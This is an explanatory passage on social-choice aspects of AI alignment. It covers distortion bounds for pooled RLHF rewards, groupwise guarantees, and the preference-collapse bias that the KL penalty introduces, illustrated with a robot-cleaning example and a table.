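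In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, including Haghtalab, who also co-wrote the paper by Gölz and colleagues, defend the standard method. For pooled rewards of capped size, they attribute the exponential loss to the mismatch between the comparisons and the reference policy. In a representative case, distortion grows in proportion to βB, up to logarithmic factors, where B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the comparisons and its probability under the reference policy. Without a mismatch, a case Gölz and colleagues had left open, distortion grows only in proportion to β, which is the best possible rate. A developer who pools labels should therefore draw the comparisons from the policy that will serve as the reference.

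All these bounds concern the average, which can be high while one group does badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) computes a separate ratio for each group, relative to the best single lottery for that group. If agents 1 and 2 form one group and agent 3 another, the larger of the two ratios is 2.25 for B, 4 for C, and infinite for A, because agent 3 gets nothing from A.

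Their method gives different groups different lotteries and matches the bound D for every group as the data grow. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, its worst group had an average ratio of 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The test used simulated comparisons for training but held-out ratings to measure welfare. Three residents who share a robot cannot each have their own policy, but the developer can still report the ratio for each of them.

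### Preference collapse

A minority preference can disappear from the learned policy even if the reward model is correct and the optimisation succeeds. Maximising a reward without any penalty always selects the highest-scoring option, so if the labels favour one option over another by 51% to 49%, the policy chooses the first every time. Developers usually add a penalty for departing from the reference policy, but Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that the penalty itself introduces a bias.

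If λ is the strength of the penalty, the best policy is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / λ).

Suppose a robot can clean quickly or quietly, and 40% of labels favour quiet cleaning. A correct Bradley-Terry reward is then 0.41 higher for quick cleaning. The table shows how often the trained robot cleans quietly.

| Quiet cleaning under the reference policy | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 1.7% |
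| 10% | 6.9% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.02% |

Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse. It can also affect a majority preference. If the reference policy cleans quickly only 1% of the time, the robot trained with λ = 1 does so 1.5% of the time, although 60% of labels favour cleaning quickly. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, the reference language models often gave nearly all the probability to one of two answers. The researchers suggest that this may be due to length, because a longer answer usually has a much lower probability than a shorter one.

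To remove the bias, they replace the penalty with a bonus of −log π(y). The best policy is then proportional to exp(r(y)), so the robot cleans quietly 40% of the time whatever the reference policy did. They prove that this is the only form of bonus that removes the bias, apart from terms that do not affect the result.

With language models, the bonus also encouraged nonsense. On a model with 1.3 billion parameters, perplexity, which is generally lower for more natural text, rose from about 7 to over 2,300. The method therefore applies the bonus only to answers that the reference model considers reasonably likely, and keeps the usual penalty for the rest. On a 7-billion-parameter model, this version reduced the KL divergence between the policy and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57. Perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64, and the average answer grew from 108 to 254 tokens. The KL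 divergence was measured against the reward model, so it does not show whether people liked the answers better.

Matching the labels is also a questionable goal when one answer is correct, and Xiao and colleagues limit it to questions of opinion or preference. Matching does not maximise welfare either. With the pooled rewards from the running example, a matching policy would produce A 39% of the time, B 37% and C 24%. Agent 3's expected return would rise from 0 under A to 3.6, and the total would rise from 8 to 9.5, which is still less than the 10 from always choosing B.
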